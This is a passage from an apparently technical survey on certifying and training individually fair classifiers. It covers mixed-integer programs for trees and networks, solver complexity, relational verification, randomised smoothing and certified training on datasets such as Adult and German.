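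The index compares averages, so it does not guarantee that each pair of similar people gets the same decision. Suppose an applicant's ten nearest neighbours are five men and five women, and the tree approves three of each. The approval rate is 60% for the men, the women and the whole neighbourhood, so the index is zero there, even though the tree approves some of the men and refuses some of the similar women.

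Aghaei and colleagues removed the protected attributes before training, so their trees satisfy attribute-flip fairness whatever parameters the solver chooses. The penalty targets discrimination through other features. On one part of the Adult data, it reduced the index from 0.7% to 0.32%.

Aghaei and colleagues trained their trees on samples of 1,000 to 5,000 people, with a time limit of five hours. Solving took an average of 4.4 hours on Adult and slightly over five hours on Compas and the Credit data, so most runs on those two datasets probably ended without a proof of optimality. Fair logistic regression took less than 20 seconds. Aghaei and colleagues argue that training is seldom urgent, that the solver usually finds a nearly optimal tree early, and that the finished tree makes a prediction in milliseconds. These are fair points, but a lender who wants proof that no better fair tree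 exists must still wait for the search to finish.

Later programs for trees are stronger, but their fairness constraints mostly apply to groups rather than individuals. *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021) represents each correctly classified person as a unit of flow from the top of the tree to a leaf, which avoids big-M constants and tightens the relaxation. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) adds group-fairness constraints to a similar program. The resulting program scales better than earlier ones, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) concludes that mixed-integer programs for fair trees still do not scale well beyond small datasets and shallow trees.

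Dynamic programming is a faster exact alternative that builds the best tree from the best solutions for its subtrees. It is poorly suited to pairwise fairness because two similar people may end up in different subtrees, which can then no longer be optimised separately.

*Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) finds that only a few methods for fair trees address individual fairness. Vidal and Ferry explain that most methods use easier substitutes because directly enforcing pairwise constraints is "generally intractable". Linear scores are an exception because the worst pair has a simple formula.

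Small trees are also easy to certify after training. If each test uses one feature, every leaf covers a box of possible people. A tree with three levels of tests has at most eight leaves, and so at most 28 pairs of leaves. For each pair with different decisions, an auditor checks whether the two boxes are close enough, feature by feature, to contain similar people. This gives an exact global answer without a solver, even for a tree that uses sensitive attributes. As with networks, a tree will fail certification if its decision depends on a continuous feature that may vary between similar people.

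Rule sets approve a person who satisfies at least one rule in a list, such as "income above $40,000 and no missed payments". Němeček and colleagues tested rule sets under their group fairness constraints in a preliminary experiment. Results with a single rule were promising, and accuracy even rose when they added the constraints. But with three rules, the solver sometimes failed to find a good classifier within four hours. Specialised algorithms scale better. Vidal and Ferry describe one that handles hundreds of thousands of examples if there are few features. It produces rule lists, which apply their rules in a fixed order, and its fair version enforces group criteria.

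### Why networks are harder to train than to verify

In a verification program, a neuron's weights are known numbers, so its weighted sum is linear in the unknown inputs. In a training program, the weights are unknown. The first layer's weighted sums are still linear, because they multiply unknown weights by the known features of people in the training data. Every later layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown activations, and a MILP cannot contain such products directly.

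Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, avoid the problem by restricting the network. Each hidden neuron outputs only +1 or −1, and each weight w is a whole number between −P and P. A binary variable u is 1 when the neuron outputs +1 and 0 when it outputs −1. Four inequalities then define the product c of the weight and the output:

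w − 2P(1 − u) ≤ c ≤ w + 2P(1 − u) and −w − 2Pu ≤ c ≤ −w + 2Pu.

The first pair forces c = w when u = 1, and the second forces c = −w when u = 0. A ReLU neuron can output any value in a range, so its product with an unknown weight would need more binary variables or an approximation.

The program also needs a separate copy of the activations for every person in the training data. The networks of Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith have one hidden layer of 16 neurons and two outputs, so each person adds at least 16 binary variables and 32 products. With 280 people, the hidden layer needs 4,480 binary variables. Certifying the same network for all similar pairs takes only 32 binary variables, because it requires just two copies of the activations.

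The experiments are very small, even though they have no fairness constraints. With more than about 200 people from Adult, the solving time of the two more accurate versions rose steeply, and with 800 people, every run reached the ten-hour limit. Earlier work on binarised networks, whose weights are also limited to a few values such as −1 and 1, used 100 to 160 training examples.

| Work | Model | People in training data | When the solver stopped |
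|---|---|---|---|
| Aghaei and colleagues | Decision tree with a penalty on unequal treatment of neighbours | 1,000 to 5,000 | Five-hour limit, with averages of 4.4 to 5.1 hours |
| Němeček and colleagues | Linear classifier with group constraints | 10,000 | Four-hour limit |
| Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith | Network with 16 hidden neurons, no fairness constraints | Up to 280 | 90% training accuracy or ten hours |
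| Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith | The same network | 800 | Ten hours in every run |

Solvers returned usable classifiers at these sizes, but they can prove optimality only for smaller problems. Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith let the solver stop at 90% training accuracy, partly because a perfect fit to so few people would probably generalise badly. Justin and colleagues found more encouraging results for group fairness. On small datasets, exact methods produced considerably fairer models than simpler heuristics did, without losing accuracy.

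To use more data, Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith split 25,000 people from Adult into 250 batches of 100, trained a network on each batch and averaged the weights over several rounds. The averaged network was 83.8% accurate on test data, compared with 83.7% for gradient descent, but training took 18,900 seconds instead of 319. It also loses the solver's guarantee, because averaging the best networks for separate batches need not produce the best network for all the data.

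Batches would weaken fairness constraints as well. In one round, only 0.4% of the 312 million pairs have both members in the same batch, and averaging fair networks can produce an unfair one. With linear scores, though, if several sets of weights satisfy the whole-domain condition, so does their average.

To guarantee fairness over a network's whole input space, the solver would have to choose weights that work for every possible similar pair. Lazy constraints could be used to attempt this. After each candidate network, a verification program would search for the similar pair whose outputs differ most, and the training program would add two copies of the network to make the outputs for that pair agree. Each pair would add 32 binary variables and 64 products to a program that already uses up ten hours with 800 people.

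## Why solving time grows and what shortens it

A program that certifies a network has far fewer binary variables than one that trains it, but its solving time can still rise steeply as the network grows. Most of the causes multiply the number of cases the solver may have to consider.

### What makes the search longer

Every unstable ReLU neuron, meaning one that can be on or off, adds a binary variable, and the product network contains each neuron twice. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the complexity of MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, is exponential in the number of unstable neurons. That number depends on both the network and the inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in two copies of an image classifier while letting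 different shares of the inputs vary. The right-hand column gives the number of on/off patterns for each of their average counts.

| Share of inputs that vary | Unstable neurons, out of 2,068 | On/off patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17.2 | about 10⁵ |
| 25% | 36.0 | about 10¹¹ |
| 50% | 83.4 | about 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 406.2 | about 10¹²² |

Letting eight times as many pixels vary, each by at most 5% of its range in either direction, produced about 24 times as many unstable neurons. A global fairness certificate lets every feature vary over its whole range, although tabular data have far fewer features than images have pixels.

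Global certificates also need neuron bounds that hold for every possible applicant, and the wider these bounds are, the weaker the relaxation. In the one-neuron model from the encoding example, the weighted sum t ranges from −0.6 to 0.8, and the relaxation can overstate the neuron's output by up to 0.343. Among people similar to an applicant with r = 0.2 and s = 0, t ranges only from −0.5 to 0.1, and the overstatement is at most 0.083. In a deep network, the errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so the solver has to branch more often.

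Some of the people who widen these ranges could never apply. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) gives the example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. A MILP can exclude such people if someone adds a linear constraint that rules them out, such as requiring that years of work not exceed age minus 15.

A sigmoid adds more cases than a ReLU neuron does. Benussi and colleagues place a grid on each sigmoid, which adds M binary variables per unit and copy. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, so a sigmoid has M cases, while an unstable ReLU neuron has two. With M = 32, one sigmoid multiplies the number of cases as much as five unstable ReLU neurons. Two copies of a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output have at most 2⁷⁴ combinations of cases, or 2³³⁰ if the hidden neurons are also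 sigmoids. A finer grid also slows each step of the search. Benussi and colleagues bound the time for one linear program by the cube of M times the network's width and depth, so doubling M could make a step up to eight times slower.

Categorical features also multiply the cases. The sensitive attributes in IPUMS Adult have 212,380 combinations, which form about 22.6 billion pairs. A MILP can describe one person's sensitive attributes with 55 binary variables and a whole number for age, so it does not have to list them all. IPUMS Adult has about 35,000 times as many combinations as Law School, but on the original networks, the majority vote by Mohammadi and colleagues took only about 300 times as long per person for IPUMS Adult as for Law School.

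Training repeats the solve whenever the weights change, because the neuron bounds and the relaxation both depend on the weights. Benussi and colleagues trained their Adult networks for 400 epochs, half of them with the fairness term. If each of those 200 epochs covered the whole training set, training would require about 7.2 million solves. Training took two to six hours, which would leave one to three milliseconds per solve, so the implementation probably ran fewer.

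If training repeats until a verifier finds no counterexample, the number of solves is not known in advance. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, use such a loop to make a robot's controller obey given rules. They warn that the loop may run for a very long time, or forever, even when a suitable network exists, but argue that it ends with high probability.

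### What complexity theory says

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, and Wicker and colleagues cite that proof for an optimisation problem in fairness certification. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

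A short construction shows that certifying attribute-flip fairness is at least as hard as verifying an ordinary property of one network. Take any ReLU network g whose output never exceeds a constant K, and add a sensitive attribute s that is 0 or 1:

f(x, s) = max(0, g(x) − K(1 − s)).

The score is 0 when s = 0 and max(0, g(x)) when s = 1. Two people who differ only in s therefore get different scores exactly when g(x) is positive. This makes certifying f at least as hard as determining whether g ever exceeds zero, which is NP-hard.

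NP-hardness does not prove that exponential time is necessary, because the P versus NP question remains open. Branch and bound, however, can take exponential time whatever the answer. Suppose a program has 101 binary variables and requires twice their sum to equal 101. No solution exists, because twice a whole number is even. The relaxation can be solved by setting every variable to ½, and it remains solvable after any 50 variables have been fixed. Plain branch and bound must therefore fix at least 51 variables along every path, which creates more than two quadrillion branches.

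Researchers used to support stronger claims with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true/false values can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent is of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

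The hypothesis therefore no longer supports the claim that certification must take exponential time. The claim may still be true, since Fortnow points out that refuting the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. He also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. A MILP can express Subset Sum with one binary variable per number, so the refutation does not provide a faster general algorithm for MILPs either.

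The algorithm has not made practical solvers faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in practical SAT solvers. Neither source reports any effect on mixed-integer solvers.

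### A useful bound and a closed gap

A solver can produce a useful certificate long before it finishes. In longer runs by Benussi and colleagues, δ\* improved most in the first 200 seconds, so the 180-second limit in their main experiments captures most of the early improvement. They conclude that the bound stabilises fairly quickly in practice, despite the exponential worst case.

The experiment tracks the upper bound, which may stop improving while still far above the gap of any real pair. Suppose the upper bound falls from 0.60 to 0.30 in 200 seconds and then barely moves, while the most unequal pair found so far has a gap of 0.12, which is the lower bound. This certifies the classifier for a lender with a tolerance of 0.35, but a lender with a tolerance of 0.20 has neither a certificate nor a counterexample, and bringing the two bounds together could take days. An auditor needs both bounds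 to judge whether more time is likely to help. More time does not remove the errors from the similarity box and the sigmoid grid.

The difference between a useful bound and a closed gap may also explain conflicting accounts of how far the method scales. Wicker and colleagues write that global certification works only for networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, a realistic limit when the tolerance is strict. Benussi and colleagues obtained bounds for 4,096 hidden neurons, but these are useful only when the tolerance is generous.

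### Narrower bounds and cutting planes

Narrower neuron bounds tighten the relaxation and remove binary variables. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes how MIPVerify computes these bounds in three stages: interval arithmetic, then linear programs, then a MILP that finds the precise range. Each stage takes longer than the one before, so a later stage shortens the total solving time only if it saves more time in the main search than it adds.

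Categorical features make it easy to tighten the bounds on a neuron. Suppose a neuron adds 2 for each of three marital statuses. Interval arithmetic treats the three binary variables as independent and gives a range from 0 to 6. But each person has exactly one status, so the sum is always 2. A linear program that includes that constraint finds this value.

The clearest measured speedup comes from robustness verification, where Tjeng and colleagues made their checks about 17 times faster by computing bounds only for images near the one being checked. A global fairness certificate must cover the whole population, so it can't restrict its bounds to the area around one applicant. But the population can be divided into smaller groups with separate bounds for each, as Fairify does.

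Adding cutting planes also tightens the relaxation. These are linear constraints that every whole-number solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. In the earlier scoring example, owning a home added 0.5 to the distance between two applicants and having a guarantor added 0.4, and the limit was 0.8. Similar applicants therefore cannot differ in both, which gives the cut a + b ≤ 1. This cut lowers the relaxation's optimum from 0.1875 to 0.18, the exact answer, and the solver does not need to branch. A cut also settles the program with 101 variables, because halving its equation makes the sum 50.5, which is impossible for whole numbers.

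Commercial solvers add cuts automatically, and fairness studies that use them report total solving times, so how much of the speed comes from cuts is unknown. Vidal and Ferry list cutting planes among several solver improvements and write that no single technique explains the overall gain.

### Linking the two copies

The usual relaxation treats the two copies of a network separately, so it can give different scores to identical people. A verifier can prevent much of this by also tracking the difference between matching neurons. If one copy's neuron receives t′ and the other's receives a smaller or equal t″, their outputs satisfy

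0 ≤ y′ − y″ ≤ t′ − t″,

because a ReLU never enlarges a difference.

In the one-neuron model, t′ − t″ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so linking the copies gives a bound of 0.5 on the score gap without branching. The separate relaxations gave 0.629 and needed a branching step to reach 0.5. The link also needs a relaxation, because its form depends on which input is larger. Before any branching, two identical applicants could still have a score gap of 0.25 in the relaxed problem. Splitting the problem into the cases t′ ≥ t″ and t′ ≤ t″ reduces that gap to zero.

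Fukuda and colleagues built a verifier, SABRE, that branches on this difference. They compared it with two methods that branch on whether a single neuron is on or off. The table shows how many problems each solved after a relaxation without branching had failed.

| Benchmark | Branching on differences | Branching on single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 67 | 9 and 12 |
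| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 54 | 23 and 27 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | 27 | 6 and 8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 33 | 23 and 24 |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR) | 23 | 28 and 31 |

On CIFAR, SABRE did worse when the two images had to be very close together and better when they could differ more. Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small permitted difference already keeps the bounds on the differences narrow, so branching on them helps little. The method is incomplete because knowing which neuron receives the larger input does not establish whether either neuron is on. Of the 230 collision-avoidance problems, 121 remained unsolved. The image tests covered only pairs of images within a small box around a given picture, not the whole input space.

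TwoSafe, the verifier by Athavale and colleagues, bounds each copy of the network and the difference between the copies layer by layer. The earlier tool they compare it with had been tested on networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons, and TwoSafe verified one with 500. Its running time is hard to predict from the number of neurons. With ε = 0.001 and a required confidence above 0.7, it verified the 500-neuron network, which recognises human activities, in 1.4 seconds. A collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons took 6,742 seconds, and a particle classifier with 80 neurons reached the two-hour limit. The 500-neuron network was the only one trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes many of them to zero. Earlier work had found that such a penalty makes verification easier.

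*Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) brings the same idea into a MILP with two sets of network variables. The method computes an interval for the difference between each pair of matching neurons, uses that interval to link the pair, and relaxes neurons whose difference is small. It certifies a privacy property, whereas Fukuda and colleagues tested robustness, as did Athavale and colleagues. One of the networks Athavale and colleagues tested predicts bar exam results, but it has only seven hidden neurons, and the test allowed small changes to all inputs rather than letting a sensitive attribute change freely.

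Linking looks promising for attribute-flip fairness because the two people match in every non-sensitive feature. In the one-neuron model, t has a range of 1.4, but changing only s alters it by at most 0.4. The gain is likely to be smaller if the similarity metric ignores several features the network relies on heavily, because the two copies can then differ widely from the first layer onwards.

### Splitting the inputs

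A verifier can also split the input space into smaller regions and certify each one separately, but halving the range of each of ten features produces 1,024 regions.

Splitting requires care when the property concerns pairs. Suppose a verifier divides applicants at a repayment record of 0.5 and compares only people within the same half. If the tolerance is 0.1, applicants with records of 0.48 and 0.52 are similar, but the verifier never compares them. Athavale and colleagues warn that such a split is unsound because it can miss counterexamples that straddle the boundary. Their tool instead splits a joint description of the two inputs, which makes neighbouring regions overlap slightly. In a MILP, a simple solution is to split only one person's range. If that person's record lies between 0 and 0.5, the other's may lie between 0 and 0.6.

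Attribute-flip fairness avoids the problem if the verifier splits only on non-sensitive features. The two people being compared have the same values for those features, so they always fall in the same region. Fairify and FairQuant can therefore split the population into non-overlapping regions, and their results are direct evidence that input splitting works for fairness verification.

### GPUs and faster solvers

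Most general MILP solvers solve a linear program at each step of the search, work that is difficult to spread over the thousands of small processors in a GPU. α-β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification, replaces these linear programs with linear bounds that it passes through the network by matrix multiplication. It tightens the bounds with gradient steps and can process many branches at once.

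Kim and colleagues' test of α-β-CROWN showed that these strengths have not yet carried over to fairness certificates. Competition results are a limited guide to how a tool will handle pairs of people, because the standard benchmarks, as Fukuda and colleagues note, typically concern local robustness. Athavale and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for global robustness.

Wicker and colleagues apply fast bounds to fairness one person at a time. They enclose everyone similar to that person in a box and use interval arithmetic to bound the network's output over the box. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions, so a lender could run the check while processing an application. An exact MILP may need exponentially many steps for the same person. However, the fast bound can be much looser than the MILP's, and checking one person doesn't certify fairness for applicants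 elsewhere in the input space. Wicker and colleagues report that the approach let them certify networks about two orders of magnitude larger than those in earlier fairness work.

General progress in solvers also helps, though less than one might expect from the reported speed-ups. Vidal and Ferry report a thousandfold to millionfold speed-up. If each unstable neuron doubled the solving time, that would offset ten to twenty more of them, or only five to ten in the original network, because the problem contains two copies of it. In practice, solvers discard many branches early, so the gain is usually larger, but a tighter relaxation can remove whole branches that a faster machine would still have to search.

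For sparse linear regression, Vidal and Ferry describe a recent branch-and-bound method that combines a tighter relaxation with GPU computation and handles up to 100,000 features. In fairness verification, HyFair provides the most direct measurement of the effect of changing solvers. On one Adult network, its MILP solver found a first counterexample about 160 times faster than Fairify's logic solver, but proving that no counterexample exists usually takes much longer than finding one.

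## Gradient-based training with approximate fairness constraints

To penalise unfairness during training, a developer needs to know how differently the network treats similar people. A MILP solver can find the largest gap in treatment, but it has to search again whenever the weights change. Gradient-based methods use faster alternatives. SenSR uses the worst case found by a quick search, which may understate the unfairness. Certified training uses an upper bound that takes only a few matrix multiplications to compute but may greatly overstate the unfairness. Other methods add noise to the inputs or the sensitive attribute instead of computing the gap.

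### Searching for unfair neighbours

SenSR, the training method of Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, uses gradient ascent to change the features of each person in a batch, but not the recorded outcome, so that the network's prediction error rises. A penalty that grows with distance applies to all changes except those along the sensitive directions. Gradient descent then updates the weights to reduce the error on these altered people. Each ascent step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so using ten of them makes training take roughly eleven times as long.

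Benussi and colleagues say the method reduces bias but gives no formal guarantee. The earlier one-neuron model, max(0, r + 0.4s − 0.6), shows how the search can fail. For an applicant with r = 0.2 and s = 0, the neuron is off, so small changes to r or s leave her score at 0 and the gradient is zero. The search never moves, so it misses a similar applicant with r = 0.3 and s = 1, who scores 0.1. Random starting points make such failures rarer but cannot rule them out.

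### Adding noise to the inputs

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, leave training unchanged and alter the finished classifier f. Their method, randomised smoothing, replaces the decision for a person x with a probability:

h(x) = the chance that f approves x + t,

where t is random noise with a density proportional to e^(−2d(0, t)) and d is a weighted similarity metric.

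The proof compares two people at distance D. By the triangle inequality, shifting the noise from one person to the other changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e²ᴰ. Their chances of approval therefore differ by at most that factor, and so do their chances of refusal. The absolute difference between their chances of approval is then at most (e²ᴰ − 1)/(e²ᴰ + 1), which is never more than D. This bound is the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues, and it holds for every pair of people and any classifier f.

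The noise has to be large. Suppose f approves applicants with a repayment record above 0.5, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their records. The noise then has an average size of 0.5, half the feature's range. Applicants with records of 0.45 and 0.55 get approval chances of 45.2% and 54.8%, a difference within the metric's ten-point limit. But an applicant with the worst possible record still has an 18% chance, and one with a perfect record has only 82%. If the lender approves everyone whose chance exceeds 50%, the applicants with records of 0.45 and 0.55 get different decisions again.

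The theorem does not cover a metric that ignores sex, the kind of case that matters most for fairness. Such a metric gives sex zero weight, so the noise on that feature would have to spread evenly over an infinite range, which no probability distribution can do. Averaging the decision over both sexes would solve the problem, but that is close to the majority vote of Mohammadi and colleagues.

In their experiments, Yeom and Fredrikson take the metric from a linear model trained on the same data. They prove that the tightest weighted metric for a linear regression with coefficients βᵢ is the sum, over all features, of |βᵢ| times the difference in feature i. A regulator can inspect these weights, which is easier than devising a metric from scratch. But if the linear model relies on sex, the metric also allows the network to rely on it. On four datasets, networks smoothed with Gaussian noise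 were often about as accurate as the originals.

Nobody can compute h(x) exactly for a large network, so a lender has to estimate it from random samples, which makes the guarantee statistical. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 predictions per applicant are enough to estimate the true chance within one percentage point with 99% confidence. Wicker and colleagues call such guarantees much weaker than those of a MILP. That is reasonable for the sampled classifier, but the theorem about the exact classifier covers every pair.

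*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing to photographs. A MILP is unsuitable for photographs because the networks are too large and no simple rule about pixels describes a similar person. The paper's system, LASSI, uses Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers z and back without loss. The average z for people with pale skin minus the average z for people without it gives a direction a along which skin tone changes. The people similar to z lie on the line segment z + ta, with |t| ≤ ε.

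For each training image, LASSI samples random points on the segment, finds the one whose internal representation is furthest from that of z, and adjusts the weights to reduce the distance. Sampling can miss the worst point, so the certificate comes from two rounds of smoothing after training:

1. The data producer adds noise to z many times and takes the centre of a small ball that holds at least half of the resulting representations. A theorem gives a distance r, and the centre for anyone on the segment lies within r of the one for z.
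2. The data consumer adds noise to that centre many times and takes the most common class. A second theorem gives a radius within which this class cannot change.

If the radius exceeds r, everyone on the segment gets the same class. Both statements hold only with high probability. If each fails in at most 0.1% of cases, the certificate is correct in at least 99.8%. Peychev and colleagues report that LASSI increased certified individual fairness by up to 90% without significantly reducing accuracy. The certificate is local and depends on the generative model. If the direction for skin tone also changes a person's apparent age, the proof covers a different set of people from the one intended.

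### Training on an upper bound

Certified training lowers a provable bound on the worst case instead of the error on sampled violations. Khedr and Shoukry propose a local and a global version.

The local loss computes lower and upper limits on the network's scores for everyone similar to a person in the training data. It then uses the prediction error at whichever limit is worse for that person's recorded outcome. If an applicant repaid her loan and the limits are 0.4 and 0.8, the loss uses 0.4. The training objective is (1 − λ) times the ordinary loss plus λ times the local loss. Lowering the local loss pushes the network to be correct about everyone similar to the applicant, which is more than fairness requires, but it has no direct effect far from the training data.

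The global loss bounds the score gap between the two halves of the product network over the whole input space. As printed, the bound omits the similarity condition, so it covers every pair of applicants. Khedr and Shoukry prove that the network is fair if this bound reaches zero. This result is of little use, because such a network gives everyone the same score. In practice the global loss has a weight of only 0.005 to 0.1, and it probably works by flattening the scores while the ordinary loss preserves the differences that help prediction most.

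The certificate therefore comes from running the verifier after training. Each cell in the table gives test accuracy, then the percentage of partitions without a counterexample.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Global loss | Local loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only sensitive attributes may differ** | | | |
| Adult | 84.55%, 1.77% | 82.33%, 97.86% | 83.25%, 95.31% |
| German | 75.30%, 14.81% | 72.66%, 92.59% | 69.66%, 82.71% |
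| Compas | 68.30%, 47.22% | 65.08%, 100% | 63.82%, 100% |
| Law School | 87.60%, 34.16% | 84.90%, 70.10% | 86.69%, 86.45% |
| **Numerical features may also differ slightly** | | | |
| Adult | 84.55%, 6.40% | 82.34%, 100% | 83.81%, 61.92% |
| German | 75.30%, 8.64% | 73.00%, 95.06% | 70.00%, 86.41% |
| Compas | 68.30%, 47.22% | 65.08%, 100% | 63.19%, 100% |
| Law School | 87.60%, 6.87% | 79.92%, 51.87% | 78.69%, 78.54% |

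The gains are large, but the global loss reduced accuracy by two to four points in every case but one, and the local loss reduced it by 0.7 to 8.9 points. On German, networks trained with the local loss are no more accurate than a rule that approves everyone. Weighting fairness more heavily can have the same effect with the global loss. In a separate test on German, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the share of certified partitions from 95.06% to 100% but reduced accuracy from 73.00% to 66.33%.

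Law School is the exception to the global loss's advantage, because the local loss gives a fairer and more accurate network there under attribute-flip fairness. Khedr and Shoukry suggest that the network is too small to satisfy both objectives. Another possible reason is that the global loss also penalises differences between dissimilar students. Under the wider rule, the global loss reduced the share of positive predictions from 21.51% to 9.10%, while the local loss raised it slightly.

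The bounds take little enough compute to calculate at every training step. The final verification limits the method's scale because it has to check every partition.

### Fairness for distributions near the data

Wicker and colleagues avoid the global search by certifying an average. Their criterion, distributional individual fairness, requires the average score gap between a person and their worst-treated neighbour to stay below a tolerance. This must hold for the observed data and for every dataset that can be made from it by moving people an average distance of at most γ. A lender that trained its network on applicants in California could choose γ large enough to cover applicants in other states.

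Let G(x, ε) be an upper bound, from interval arithmetic, on the score gap between x and anyone within distance ε. For n observed people, the certified value is

the maximum of (1/n) Σ G(xᵢ, ε + φᵢ), subject to φᵢ ≥ 0 and (1/n) Σ φᵢᵖ ≤ γᵖ.

Here φᵢ is how far person i moves, and p ≥ 1 sets how heavily long moves count. Anyone similar to the moved person lies within ε + φᵢ of the original point xᵢ, so a ball of that radius around xᵢ covers both the move and the comparison. The problem has one unknown per person, regardless of the network's size.

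The bound is differentiable, so it can also serve as a training penalty. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has a job or has health insurance. Each cell gives accuracy, then the certified average gap for 1,000 test people, with ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1.

| Training | Income | Employment | Insurance |
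|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 82.0%, 1.000 | 80.9%, 0.999 | 72.1%, 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2%, 0.995 | 74.3%, 0.639 | 70.9%, 0.899 |
| Penalty with γ = 0 | 77.1%, 0.130 | 74.3%, 0.178 | 69.9%, 0.288 |
| Penalty with γ > 0 | 72.5%, 0.042 | 72.4%, 0.067 | 68.1%, 0.071 |

Interval bounds are usually loose on networks that were not trained to keep them tight, and they loosen further as networks grow, so the high values for blind and SenSR networks are not evidence that these networks are unfair. With γ = 0, training took less than five minutes on a laptop even for networks of more than 4,000 neurons. A version that penalises a lower bound on the distributional gap took less than an hour at 4,096 neurons.

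The certificates have a serious weakness. The box around x, which should contain everyone similar to x, lets feature i vary by ε√Sᵢᵢ, where S is the matrix of the metric. This bound is valid only if S is invertible. Their experiments use the SenSR metric, S = I − P, which is not invertible because it gives the sensitive directions zero weight.

In the earlier example with income and working hours, the sensitive direction was (0.6, 0.8). At ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives a box that lets income vary by 0.08 and hours by 0.06. But an applicant with income 0.2 and hours 0.1 is at distance zero from one with income 0.8 and hours 0.9, who is far outside the first applicant's box. The smallest box that contains everyone similar to the first applicant covers the full range of both features, and therefore the whole population. A MILP avoids this because its constraints can run diagonally. If the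 experiments followed the printed formula, the certified values leave out many people who are similar under the metric.

The maximisation can also stop below the true maximum, although Wicker and colleagues argue that gradient steps reach it because G rises with the radius. Suppose the bounds for two people stay near 0 until the radius has grown by almost 0.1, then jump to 1. With p = 1 and γ = 0.05, moving one person by 0.1 gives an average of 0.5, but moving each by 0.05 gives nearly 0, and no small change improves on it. When Wicker and colleagues checked the gradient method against a numerical search, it fell short in 6 of 15 cases, by up to 0.033 where typical values were about 0.3. A certificate would need a safety margin for this error.

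Even a correct certificate on the average gap does not guarantee fairness for each individual. With an average gap of 0.05 over 1,000 people, there could be 50 people whose scores can change from 0 to 1.

### Starting from a fair network

Zhang and Sun aim for attribute-flip fairness over the whole input space without verifying the trained network. Their argument has three steps:

1. Start with weights so close to zero that Fairify can prove the network fair. For a network with five hidden layers on Adult, the proof took 38.1 minutes, and the initial networks for all six datasets passed.
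2. A training step keeps a fair network fair if it meets a condition on each weight. The derivatives of the score with respect to that weight must either be equal for all values of the sensitive attribute or add up to zero across them.
3. Randomise the sensitive attribute during training so that the derivatives average zero. With k possible values, the algorithm keeps a person's true value with probability e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1) and otherwise substitutes one of the others at random. Here γ is a constant that the developer solves for before training.

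With randomisation, a hundred passes over Adult took about 122 seconds, 2% more than ordinary training, and accuracy fell by less than one point on average across the datasets. The method also handled a network with 8.4 million parameters.

A small model shows where the argument fails. Its score is v·r + w·s, where r is a repayment record from 0 to 1 and s is +1 or −1, and the lender approves scores of at least 0. Both weights start at zero, so everyone scores 0 and the model is fair. The derivative of the score with respect to w is s, and its two values add up to zero, as the second step requires.

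In one training step on 64 people, with s randomised evenly, each person's data moves w up or down by the same amount with equal probability. The expected change in w is zero, but the moves cancel exactly only about one time in ten. Otherwise w is no longer zero, and two applicants with r = 0 who differ only in s get opposite decisions.

In their key theorem, Zhang and Sun therefore claim only that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair". In the next proposition, they claim that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair, which does not follow. The proof also relies on a linear approximation to the effect of each update, although a network is not linear in its weights.

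They use Chebyshev's inequality to limit the deviations. If one person's contribution to an update has standard deviation σ, the chance that a batch of b people moves a value by more than τ is at most σ²/(bτ²). This bound shrinks as b grows but never reaches zero, and it applies only to a single update. A hundred passes over the Adult dataset in batches of 64 make about 40,000 updates. For the inequality to guarantee that the chance of any deviation larger than σ across all these updates is below 1%, each batch would need about four million people.

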